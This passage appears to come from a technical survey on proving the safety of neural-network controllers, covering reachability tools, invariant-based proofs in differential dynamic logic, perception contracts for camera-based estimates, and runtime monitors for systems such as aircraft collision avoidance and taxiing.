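An engineer can also use ordinary model checking by dividing the state space into cells. Each cell becomes one state of a finite graph. The graph has an arrow from one cell to another if the system can move from some point in the first to some point in the second.

With cells half a metre wide, the lane example has four cells between −1 and 1. From the cell [0.5, 1], the next position lies between 0.15 and 0.6, so one arrow leads to [0, 0.5] and another back to [0.5, 1]. No arrow leads outside [−1, 1], which proves that the car stays there for any number of steps. The real car leaves [0.5, 1] within two steps, but the graph contains a run that stays in that cell forever, so the cells are too coarse to prove that the car approaches the middle.

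*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The networks are loosely modelled on the vertical advisories of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. The networks choose among nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

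For each cell, a network verification tool determines which advisories the network might give somewhere in it. If there are several, the method splits the cell, unless the cell has reached a minimum size. To save time, the method first runs the network at the cell's corners. If the corners give different advisories, the cell needs splitting, so the method skips the slower verification tool. The method took 656 seconds for the full model, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

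The aircraft model assigns probabilities to the accelerations of both aircraft. The other aircraft accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability. After an advisory to climb or descend, the pilot's response is delayed by a second, and there is a 20% chance of accelerating the wrong way. Katz and colleagues compute an upper bound P(c) on the probability of a near mid-air collision from cell c:

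P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′).

Here A(c) is the set of advisories possible in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that this outcome can lead to under advisory a. Cells in the collision region have P = 1. The formula is conservative because its two maximums select the worst advisory possible in the cell and the worst cell that each outcome could reach.

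These assumptions can make the bound useless if the cells are too large. In a simplified version with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, the first division into 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1, which allows a collision every time. Further splitting near dangerous states reduced the bound to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and 0.0268 with 12 million. The network and the aircraft model did not change, so the improvement came entirely from a more precise calculation.

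For the full model, Katz and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.0605 for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The calculation took about 10 days on nine processor cores. The bound is for the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast, rather than an average over encounters. It also depends on the assumed probabilities, and no longer holds if real pilots respond wrongly more than 20% of the time.

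The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so Katz and colleagues recommend the method for controllers that read a few physical quantities, not for those that read images.

### What current tools can verify

The 2025 and 2026 competitions used the same 12 benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts in both years. The main change was speed. The time for one proof about a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 with JuliaReach. No controller in the suite has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest plants have 12 state variables.

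Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 suite, after replacing continuous motion with discrete steps. CLIPPER produced usable results for ten, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. Four of those ten have specifications that fail in the discrete model, so the tools only compute reachable sets for them. The table shows the other eight of the 12 instances, of which CLIPPER certified six.

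| Instance | State variables | CLIPPER, discrete steps | CORA, discrete steps | Competition tools that verified it in continuous time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | all four |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 s | inconclusive | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
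| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | all four |
| Quadrotor | 12 | inconclusive | inconclusive | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | inconclusive | none |

The six systems CLIPPER certified have four or six state variables. It also handles an airplane with 12, but the airplane's specification fails. No tool in the discrete-time comparison solved the quadrotor or docking problem. In continuous time, CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. Docking has only four state variables but remains unsolved in both settings. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety condition, in which the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

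The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CLIPPER verified it about eight times as fast as the other, and JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the robust one. An engineer whose proof fails may therefore be able to retrain the controller instead of restricting the environment model.

Some tools succeeded only after narrowing the starting set. Their proofs are correct but cover far less than the benchmark requires. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the official starting set, in which six variables range from −0.4 to 0.4. It succeeded with ranges from −0.004 to 0.004, which cover one part in 10¹² of the original volume. CORA's proof for a cart balancing a pole covers 40% of the range of each of four variables, or about 2.6% of the volume.

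The discrete-time results also don't automatically hold in continuous time. The discrete model uses forward Euler integration, which updates the state by adding its current rate of change multiplied by the step length. In the TORA model, this makes the swings of a frictionless object on a spring grow by about 12% per half-second step, though the real swings would stay the same size. This probably explains why two TORA controllers fail in the discrete model although all four competition tools verify them in continuous time.

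For the first TORA controller, the published definition uses one-second steps and requires the cart to stay between −2 and 2. A hand calculation from the centre of the starting set puts it at about −2.65 after three steps, which is too soon for the network's output to affect the cart's position. CLIPPER and four other tools nevertheless report a successful proof, so they presumably ran a different model from the printed one. Anyone relying on such a result should check the model file as well as the paper.

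### What the benchmarks assume about the environment

The cruise-control benchmark, described in the first section, allows only one behaviour from the lead car, a constant command of −2 m/s². The car's acceleration starts at zero and follows

a′(t) = −2a(t) − 4 − 0.0001·v(t)²,

where a′(t) is the rate of change of the acceleration and the last term represents air drag. The braking therefore builds up from zero and comes within about 2% of its full strength of just over 2 m/s² after two seconds. By the end of the run, the lead car has slowed from about 32 to about 23 m/s.

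The proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds in the given ranges, but only for the first five seconds and only for a constant braking command of −2 m/s². It does not cover a command of −3 m/s² or a driver who brakes and then releases the pedal. It does not cover gentler braking either, because nobody has shown that a constant −2 m/s² is the worst case for this network. The proof also assumes that the follower knows the gap and both speeds exactly.

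An engineer could include every command from 0 to −2 m/s² by changing the disturbance set. In CLIPPER's form of the equations, the lead car's acceleration would get a disturbance between 0 and 4, where 0 gives the original command and 4 cancels it. The command could then change at every 0.1-second step. A proof would then cover a range of driver behaviour, but the benchmark does not include this case, so its published running times don't show how hard it would be to prove.

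The other systems in CLIPPER's tests have similarly narrow environments. Only the unicycle has a non-zero disturbance, which changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach treated this disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies over time. The published results therefore show much more about how tools handle uncertain starting states than about how they handle a changing environment.

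VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark in the competition, shows how much one assumption about the environment can matter. After most advisories, the pilot can choose among three accelerations, and the property should hold for every choice over ten seconds, which allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. For tools that can't handle them all, the organisers permit a fixed rule in which the pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

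In one case the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another that is 129 to 133 feet below. With the middle acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. With the acceleration that brings them closer, CORA and CROWN-Reach find a violation. The networks and starting states are the same in both checks, so the proof depends on excluding accelerations that the benchmark allows the pilot to choose.

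## Proving safety for unlimited time with a set of safe actions

Reachability tools prove safety for a fixed period, such as the five seconds of the cruise-control benchmark. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that over-approximation limits these guarantees to a few seconds at most in practice, which is not enough for a flight of several hours. An engineer can remove the time limit with an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

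The engineer first defines a safe-action set, which gives the permitted actions for each state and serves as the network's contract in assume-guarantee terms. The engineer then proves that any controller restricted to these actions keeps the system inside the invariant under the environment assumption. This proof does not involve the network. Finally, a neural network verifier checks that the network's action belongs to the safe-action set in every state of the invariant.

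### The lane example without a time limit

In the lane example, the car moves according to x′ = x + 0.5u + w and must stay within 1.5 metres of the middle. Suppose that gusts can now push it by up to 0.3 metres per step, and take |x| ≤ 1 as the invariant. The next position satisfies

|x′| ≤ |x + 0.5u| + 0.3,

so the car stays inside the invariant if |x + 0.5u| ≤ 0.7. This inequality defines the safe-action set. At x = 1 it permits any u from −3.4 to −0.6, and at x = 0 any u from −1.4 to 1.4. A car that starts inside the invariant and always takes a permitted action is still inside after one step, and by induction after any number of steps.

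The network computes u = −x, so |x + 0.5u| = 0.5|x|. This is at most 0.5 inside the invariant, so the network passes with 0.2 to spare, and the same invariant would hold for gusts of up to 0.5 metres.

The verifier analyses only one step, so its approximation errors can't accumulate. With the linear bounds used earlier for this network, the largest computed value of x + 0.5u is 1 − 0.5α. Any slope α of at least 0.6 is enough to prove safety for unlimited time.

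A failed check does not prove that the car will leave its lane. If a different network chose u = −0.5 at x = 1, a gust could carry the car to 1.05 metres. That is outside the invariant but well within the 1.5-metre limit, so a proof with a larger invariant might succeed.

A guarantee for unlimited time also needs an assumption that holds for unlimited time. If gusts exceed the bound once in a million steps, then at ten steps a second one does so about every 28 hours. That gust may push the car out of the invariant, into states where nobody has checked the network.

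### Turning a logic proof into a query about the network

A real car moves continuously between control decisions, so the engineer needs a way to reason about differential equations. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use a logic for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. A program in this logic can leave a choice open, for example by picking any acceleration that passes a test. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of program α. The safety claim has the form

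start → [(controller; plant)*] safe,

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof.

Their main example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap, c the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between control decisions. The invariant requires d > 0 and

2Bd ≥ c²,

which means that the gap is at least the braking distance c²/(2B). Full braking is always permitted. Keeping the same speed is permitted if 2B(d − cT) > c², because the car uses up cT of the gap before it can react again. A similar condition covers other accelerations. With B = 100, T = 0.1 and a closing speed of 40, the invariant requires a gap of 8, and keeping the same speed requires more than 12. At a gap of 10, the network therefore has to slow down.

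The method, called VerSAILLE, works as follows:

1. The engineer proves in KeYmaera X that a controller choosing freely from the safe-action set keeps the system safe.
2. A procedure called ModelPlex converts the safe-action set into an arithmetic formula about the current state and the chosen action. This formula contains no loops or differential equations.
3. A network verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's action violates the formula.
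4. If no such state exists, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues carries the safety proof over to the system with the network in it.

The theorem holds because every action the network takes inside the invariant is one the free-choice controller could also take. The logic proof therefore already covers every run with the network. After retraining the network, the engineer has to repeat only the search in step 3.

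The method also lets the engineer limit the check to the ranges the network was trained on. In the cruise-control study, these are 0 to 100 for the gap and −200 to 200 for the relative speed. The model discards any run that leaves these ranges, so the proof does not cover a run in which the lead car pulls away to a gap of 120 and the following car then catches up.

### Handling nonlinear conditions

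Most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities, but the braking distance contains c². Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which breaks a nonlinear query into linear ones:

1. Mosaic adds linear approximations of each nonlinear condition and keeps the original condition for later.
2. It divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions and collects the forbidden outputs for each region into a single query, so that the verifier does not analyse the same inputs repeatedly.
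3. An existing verifier finds the parts of each region where the network may produce a forbidden output. Each part is small enough for a ReLU network to follow one linear formula throughout.
4. A solver for nonlinear arithmetic inserts that linear formula into the original conditions and discards counterexamples that the approximation caused.

The last step is manageable because the solver handles only a few input variables rather than the whole network. For ReLU networks and bounded inputs, Mosaic reports a violation of the query exactly when one exists, though it may take a long time. In one aircraft case, splitting the query naively could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

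### What the case studies found

Teuber and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called NCubeV and tested it on cruise control and on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. They report a separate aircraft result for each previous advisory.

| System | ReLU units | Environment assumption | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 256 | lead car keeps a constant speed | unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs | 87 to 300 s |
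| Cruise control, retrained | 256 | same | safe except at very small gaps | 70 to 277 s |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" or "do not descend" | 270 | other aircraft flies level | safe | 21 and 17 minutes |
| Aircraft, after six other advisories | 270 | same | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

To retrain the cruise-control network, the researchers started about 13% of training runs in the regions where the verifier had found unsafe actions. After two rounds, problems remained only at gaps below 0.08, where they propose using an emergency brake. For comparison, the reachability tool NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds starting from 0.009% of the states, and three other reachability tools could not decide even that case. The tools were the versions from the 2022 competition, and some have improved since.

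The cruise-control result is more a test of the method than a proof about a usable car. If the units are metres and seconds, the braking deceleration of 100 is more than ten times what tyres allow. The proof also assumes that the lead car never brakes.

The aircraft results depend just as much on the environment assumption. After "do not climb" and "do not descend", the networks are safe if the other aircraft flies level. When it may climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found collisions in both cases. They left out the "clear of conflict" advisory, so the proofs do not cover a network that issues it too early.

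Another study trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The airship flew 30,000 test steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The training and test runs used random gusts, and the dangerous sequences of gusts were too rare to appear in them.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) drops the assumption of constant speed. On a straight single lane, the other car may brake or accelerate at any rate within its limits and change that rate at any time. The controlled car's reaction time and braking power may also vary within bounds. When the controlled car is following the other, the invariant compares their stopping distances, as in the two-car example, but with symbols in place of numbers, so one proof covers every choice of limits. KeYmaera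 X checked all the proofs in about three minutes.

Neither of Prebet and colleagues' two networks passed verification. In one, the verifier found almost 15,000 regions with unsafe actions. The researchers attribute this partly to the training simulator, in which cars ahead rarely brake hard. When the car ahead made an emergency stop and the following car had only its weakest guaranteed braking, the network's driving led to a crash in 996 of 1,000 runs.

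They trained the other network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them produced thousands of crashes. A few of these crashes occurred even when the follower braked fully, which the logic proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps had caused those few, and they disappeared with finer steps.

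### Checking only the states where the action matters

The invariant limits the inputs on which the engineer has to check the network. In the lane example, the network may output anything at x = 1.2, because a car that starts inside the invariant never gets there. The proof shows that the excluded states are unreachable, so this restriction needs no evidence about the environment beyond the assumption already in the proof.

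Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory narrow the check further. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) describes their earlier work on a fallback controller that takes over just before a collision becomes unavoidable. The team saw that the fallback and the main controller could interfere with each other and stop the vehicle from making progress, so they also looked for ways to verify the network directly.

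Genin, Papusha and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, apply this idea to an aircraft that must avoid an intruder trying to intercept it. They divide the states into four groups:

- **Safeable:** the aircraft can still avoid the intruder after the next step, whatever it does now.
- **Critical:** it can still avoid the intruder after the next step, but only if it takes a suitable action now.
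- **Unsafe:** no action now can guarantee that it will avoid the intruder.
- **Fail:** a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

The engineer needs to check the network only in critical states. Suppose the car in the lane example can steer only with |u| ≤ 1. Within 0.2 metres of the middle, every possible action gives |x + 0.5u| ≤ 0.7, so these states are safeable with respect to the invariant. The states between 0.2 and 1 metre from the middle are critical.

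In the aircraft study, two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed. Both can accelerate only up or down, and the intruder cannot accelerate as strongly as the other aircraft. Genin and colleagues divided the states into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical. The network had two hidden layers of 16 units. The solver proved it safe in 21,400 critical cubes, about 12%, and found counterexamples in over 90% of the remaining critical cubes.

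Restricting the check therefore made it feasible, but this network failed. In random simulations, only 9.9% of encounters entered a critical cube, so most test flights would have provided no evidence about the decisions that matter.

### Finding the invariant and the safe-action set

Someone has to find an invariant and a safe-action set before the network check can begin. For the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took both from earlier work on collision avoidance. A poor choice can make the proof impossible. In the lane example, no action can keep the car within 0.2 metres of the middle if gusts can push it by 0.3 metres.

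Several tools automate part of this work. *CESAR* (2023) computes the invariant and a condition under which each action is permitted. For example, a train that must stop before a given point may always brake, but may accelerate only if enough track remains. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) extends this approach to games against an adversary, which can represent the environment.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose a safe strategy. The prompt permits strategies that work only under special conditions, such as starting at an equilibrium, as long as the model's output includes those conditions. An engineer who uses such a strategy has to show that the real system meets them.

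Other researchers compute the invariant numerically. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) start with a fast reachability tool, then certify its result independently in KeYmaera X, because the tool's rounding errors and unverified code could make the result wrong. KeYmaera X's general arithmetic procedure is too slow for sets with many dimensions, so a numerical program first finds a compact witness that one zonotope lies inside another, and KeYmaera X only checks the witness. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes training a neural network on samples to serve as the certificate, then checking it against the full model with a solver.

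The physical model also has to be simple enough for a proof. The cars in these studies are points on a straight line, and the aircraft encounters have at most a few state variables. A car sliding on a wet bend would need a far more complicated model. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* adds an unlimited-time proof for a medical device with continuous dynamics and a neural controller, and a generic proof for discrete systems in four theorem provers.

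### Adding sensor error

The proofs so far assume that the network reads the exact state. Suppose the car in the lane example measures its position with an error e of up to E metres. The network then outputs u = −(x + e), so

|x + 0.5u| = 0.5·|x − e| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5E.

This stays within 0.7 if E is at most 0.4. For gusts of up to W metres, the condition becomes W + 0.5E ≤ 0.5, so a less accurate sensor reduces the largest gust allowed.

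Sensor error also enlarges the set of inputs to check. A car 1 metre from the middle may measure its distance as 1.4 metres, so the verifier has to cover readings outside the invariant and every true position that could have produced them. For a distance sensor, the manufacturer may specify E. If a network estimates the position from camera images, the engineer has to derive E from that network and the images it may receive.

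## Deriving how wrong a camera-based state estimate may be

The error of a camera-based position estimate depends on the perception network (the network that estimates the vehicle's state from images), on light and weather, and on where the vehicle is. Nobody has a formula that connects all of these to the pixels. An engineer can instead leave the camera and the network out of the model and calculate which estimates the rest of the system can tolerate. This gives a requirement for perception, which the engineer can compare with the network's measured errors.

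### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this strategy to an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses an image from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer. An industry partner supplied the safety limits, which require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

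In terms of the basic assume-guarantee rule, M1 is the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, and M2 is the camera and TaxiNet. The researchers modelled M1 as a finite automaton. Its coarsest version has three positions and three headings, where "centre" means within 2.7 metres of the line and "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of its direction. The controller chooses among three commands:

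| Command | Estimates that trigger it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | centre and straight; left and heading right; right and heading left |
| Turn right | left and straight; left and heading left; centre and heading left |
| Turn left | right and straight; right and heading right; centre and heading right |

If an aircraft that is heading straight turns right, it moves one position to the right and then heads right. If it next goes straight, it moves another position to the right, and if it turns left, it heads straight again without changing position. Left turns mirror this. The model enters an error state if the aircraft would move beyond an outer position or turn further in the direction it already faces.

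The model checker found no violation when the estimates were perfect, so the controller and dynamics are not faulty by themselves. The researchers then allowed any estimate at any moment and used the algorithm of Giannakopoulou and colleagues to compute the weakest assumption.

They had to change the step that propagates errors backwards. The original algorithm propagates errors only through M1's hidden actions, because the environment can prevent a violation by blocking a shared action. Here the updates of the true state are shared actions, since the camera observes them, but the camera can't block them because it can't stop the aircraft from moving. The modified step therefore propagates errors through these updates too, so the assumption can prevent a violation only by forbidding estimates.

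### From a true state to the allowed estimates

Suppose the aircraft is right of centre and heading right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would break the heading limit. Only a left turn is safe, so TaxiNet has to produce one of the three estimates that trigger a left turn. In metres and degrees, if the true position is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right and the true heading is 11.7 to 35 degrees to the right, the estimate must be one of these:

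- a position within 2.7 metres of the line and a heading 11.7 to 35 degrees to the right
- a position 2.7 to 8 metres to the right and a heading between 11.7 degrees left and 35 degrees right.

Whether an estimate is acceptable depends on how the controller responds to it, not on the size of the error. If the aircraft is 7.9 metres to the right of the line, TaxiNet can place it 2 metres to the left, an error of almost 10 metres, and still meet the requirement as long as it estimates a heading to the right. But if the aircraft is at 2.8 metres and 12 degrees, an estimate of 2.6 metres and 11 degrees breaks the requirement because it makes the controller go straight.

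The same procedure gives a requirement for every other true state the aircraft can reach. When the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, for example, any estimate is safe for one step. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that any perception side meeting all these requirements also satisfies the weakest assumption. Engineers can test each requirement on single labelled images, and the industry partner uses the requirements to work out a specification for the network.

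### A monitor in place of a proof

To complete the proof, the researchers would have to show that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption. They call this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and all possible conditions on the taxiway. Instead, they use the assumption as a runtime monitor that checks TaxiNet's estimates and stops normal operation when one violates the assumption. Pasareanu describes this response as a switch to a safe fail state in her slides on the project, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

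A monitor can't observe the true state, so the researchers computed a second assumption that refers only to estimates. Such an assumption can be stricter than one that also refers to true states, and for some systems it would forbid everything. For the taxiing aircraft it stays small, even with a much finer division of the taxiway:

| Positions | States of controller and dynamics | States of the assumption | Time |
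|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

In every row, the assumption has one state for each combination of position and heading except two, which never occur because the aircraft would have to enter them from beyond the edge of the taxiway. This is possible because the modelled aircraft always responds to a command in the same way, so the monitor can calculate the true state from the starting point and the commands since then. If a real aircraft skids or a crosswind pushes it sideways, the monitor's calculated state will be wrong, and the monitor may accept an estimate that leads the aircraft off the taxiway.

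The monitor can also stop the aircraft too often to be useful. To measure this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to build a probabilistic model of how often perception produces each estimate for each true position and heading. Using the model checker PRISM, they confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either safety limit. But the probability that an estimate violates the assumption tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises much more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

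The frequencies in the paper's appendix help explain this result. When the aircraft is left of centre, TaxiNet's estimate is "centre" 68% of the time. When the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, the estimate is one of the three allowed ones about 74% of the time, compared with 97% when it is left of centre and heading left. If the aircraft starts in the centre and heading straight, a hand calculation with these frequencies gives about an 8% chance that the monitor intervenes within the first two estimates. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, but it isn't an option for an aircraft about to land.

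### Perception contracts

Researchers at the University of Illinois developed a version of this idea for continuous states, called a perception contract. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates and has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every admissible environment, the estimate that the perception side produces in state x belongs to M(x).
- **Correctness:** the closed loop is safe if the controller may receive any estimate in M(x).

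A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

The lane example from the previous section shows how the tolerable error varies with the true position. The car moves by x′ = x + 0.5u + w, with gusts w of up to 0.3 metres, and the network steers by u = −x̂, where x̂ is the estimated position. The car stays within 1 metre of the middle if |x − 0.5x̂| ≤ 0.7, so the largest correct contract is

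M(x) = [2x − 1.4, 2x + 1.4].

| True position x | Allowed estimates | Allowed error x̂ − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.4 to 1.4 m | −1.4 to 1.4 m |
| 0.5 m | −0.4 to 2.4 m | −0.9 to 1.9 m |
| 1 m | 0.6 to 3.4 m | −0.4 to 2.4 m |

A single error bound for all positions can't exceed the 0.4 metres calculated earlier. The contract requires this limit only at the edge of the invariant, and only for errors that make the car seem closer to the middle than it is. A perception network that is sometimes wrong by 1 metre can therefore meet the contract, provided those errors occur only where they are harmless.

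*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) learned the centre of M(x) from data, then adjusted the set's size and shape so that the closed loop was safe. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues call an estimate correct if it leads to an action that preserves the system's invariant, however far the estimate is from the truth. Their algorithm proposes a logical formula that covers the network's estimates on a set of labelled images. A solver then checks whether the formula preserves the invariant. If it doesn't, the solver returns a counterexample, which the algorithm uses to make its next proposal. They synthesised contracts for an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows.

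Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove conformance and propose extensive tests instead, including drives with extra sensors that measure the true position. Checking the contract on such a drive reveals more than checking whether the vehicle stayed in its lane, since an error that is harmless on a dry road may violate the contract because it would be dangerous on a wet one.

### Fitting a contract to a landing system

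In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues applied contracts to a vision-based landing system. A neural network finds reference points on the runway, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from them. The simulated approach starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres, and the aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The environment has two parameters, ambient light and the angle of the sun.

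Their method alternates between fitting a contract and restricting the environment:

1. It samples states and lighting conditions, runs the perception software on them and fits M(x) as a ball. One regression gives the centre, and another gives a radius that covers a chosen share of the samples.
2. It computes the reachable set with M in place of the perception software.
3. If the reachable set stays inside the corridor, the method returns the contract and the lighting conditions it covers. If the set partly leaves the corridor, the method divides the starting states, removes some lighting conditions and starts again. If the set lies completely outside at some moment, the method reports a counterexample.

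If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n).

For the landing system, 92.4% of about 40,000 samples conformed after 12 rounds. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives a true share of at least 91.5%. Strictly, this inequality requires samples that were not used to fit the contract, but the method uses the same samples to fit the contract and to calculate the bound.

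The safety proof requires every estimate to conform to the contract, so it does not extend to the real perception software at a conformance rate of 92.4%. In 30 further simulations with about 30,000 estimates, 98.6% conformed, and an average of about 14 estimates per flight did not. One flight left the computed reachable set, although all 30 stayed inside the corridor. The proof therefore covers an idealised perception system that always conforms, while the evidence that the actual system is safe comes from simulation.

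The aircraft left the corridor in eight of ten simulations under the excluded lighting conditions. Some of these conditions have nearly normal ambient light, but glare from the sun hides the reference points on the runway. The method excludes the conditions because the system performs badly in them, but they can still occur, so an operator has to prevent landings in such light. This requires a way to measure the light at the airport.

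In a second study, of a drone flying through gates, the perception software was more sensitive to fog and poor light. Li and colleagues lowered the conformance target to 70% and reached 72.4% after 23 rounds. All 20 simulations inside the remaining conditions were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside them were unsafe. The contracts hold only if the states and conditions encountered in use have the same distribution as the samples.

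*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends perception contracts from safety to stability. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system approaches its target, to find the conditions in which the vision-based system converges.

### Using a contract in reverse

During operation the true state is unknown, so a program can't look up M(x). It can look up the reverse, the set of all true states that could have produced the current estimate y:

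M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses this set in a cruise control that estimates the gap with a camera. The controller acts on the riskiest state in the set. For instance, if an estimate of 30 metres could come from any true gap between 22 and 33 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 22 metres.

They tested the method in 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had violated safety. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%) and increased completion time by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to true states missing from the reverse set, which they had learned from data with a neural network and had not proved complete. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) also learns a map from a perceived value to its possible error, for the controller to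 use.

### Treating the estimation error as an opponent

A measured error bound can also go directly into a reachability calculation. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the estimate is x + e, where each component of e stays within a fixed limit. In the model, an adversary chooses e at every moment to try to make the system fail.

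Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, with a negative sign if x is itself a failure. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the opponent can force between time t and the end of the run. If V is positive, the system is safe from x. The calculation starts at the end of the run, where V equals l, and works backwards on a grid of states. Without other disturbances, the opponent chooses the error that minimises

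∇V(x, t) · f(x, π(x + e)),

where π is the controller, f is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V points in the direction in which V increases fastest. The opponent thus always pushes the system towards lower values.

The tool can find this minimum exactly for a simple controller. For a neural network, a verifier first bounds the outputs over all estimates that the error limit allows. The calculation then uses the worst output within those bounds, which makes the result more conservative.

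Lin and colleagues applied the method to another taxiing system, in which a simple formula turns the network's estimates into steering. The aircraft travels at 5 m/s for 20 seconds and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. They took the error limits from test images and increased them to cover a growing share of the observed errors. They proved the aircraft safe from its starting state with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% the original controller failed, but other settings of its two steering parameters were still safe.

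About 3 in 1,000 test errors thus exceed the largest bound the original controller can tolerate. If the camera supplied ten images a second and errors were independent, 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error. A single bad image would rarely matter, because the proof already lets the error take its worst value within the bound throughout the run. However, worn markings or low sun could cause many large errors in a row, and the coverage figure does not show whether large errors occur together.

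The second case study is a rover that navigates around obstacles in the dark. The assumed position error grows by 0.1 metres for every second since the rover last used its headlights. For comparison, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from each grid state with random errors. These missed many of the unsafe states that the calculation found, because random errors tend to cancel out, while the imagined opponent can keep choosing errors that push in the same direction.

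In a simpler test with one obstacle, the region of states that the verification tool NNV 2.0 marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region marked by the Hamilton-Jacobi method. The disadvantage of the Hamilton-Jacobi method is its grid. The number of grid points grows as fast with the number of variables as the number of cells in a finite model does, and the rover's grid, with three state variables and time, already has 100 million points. The grid also gives only approximate values, so a strict proof would need a bound on the numerical error.

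### Probabilistic models of perception

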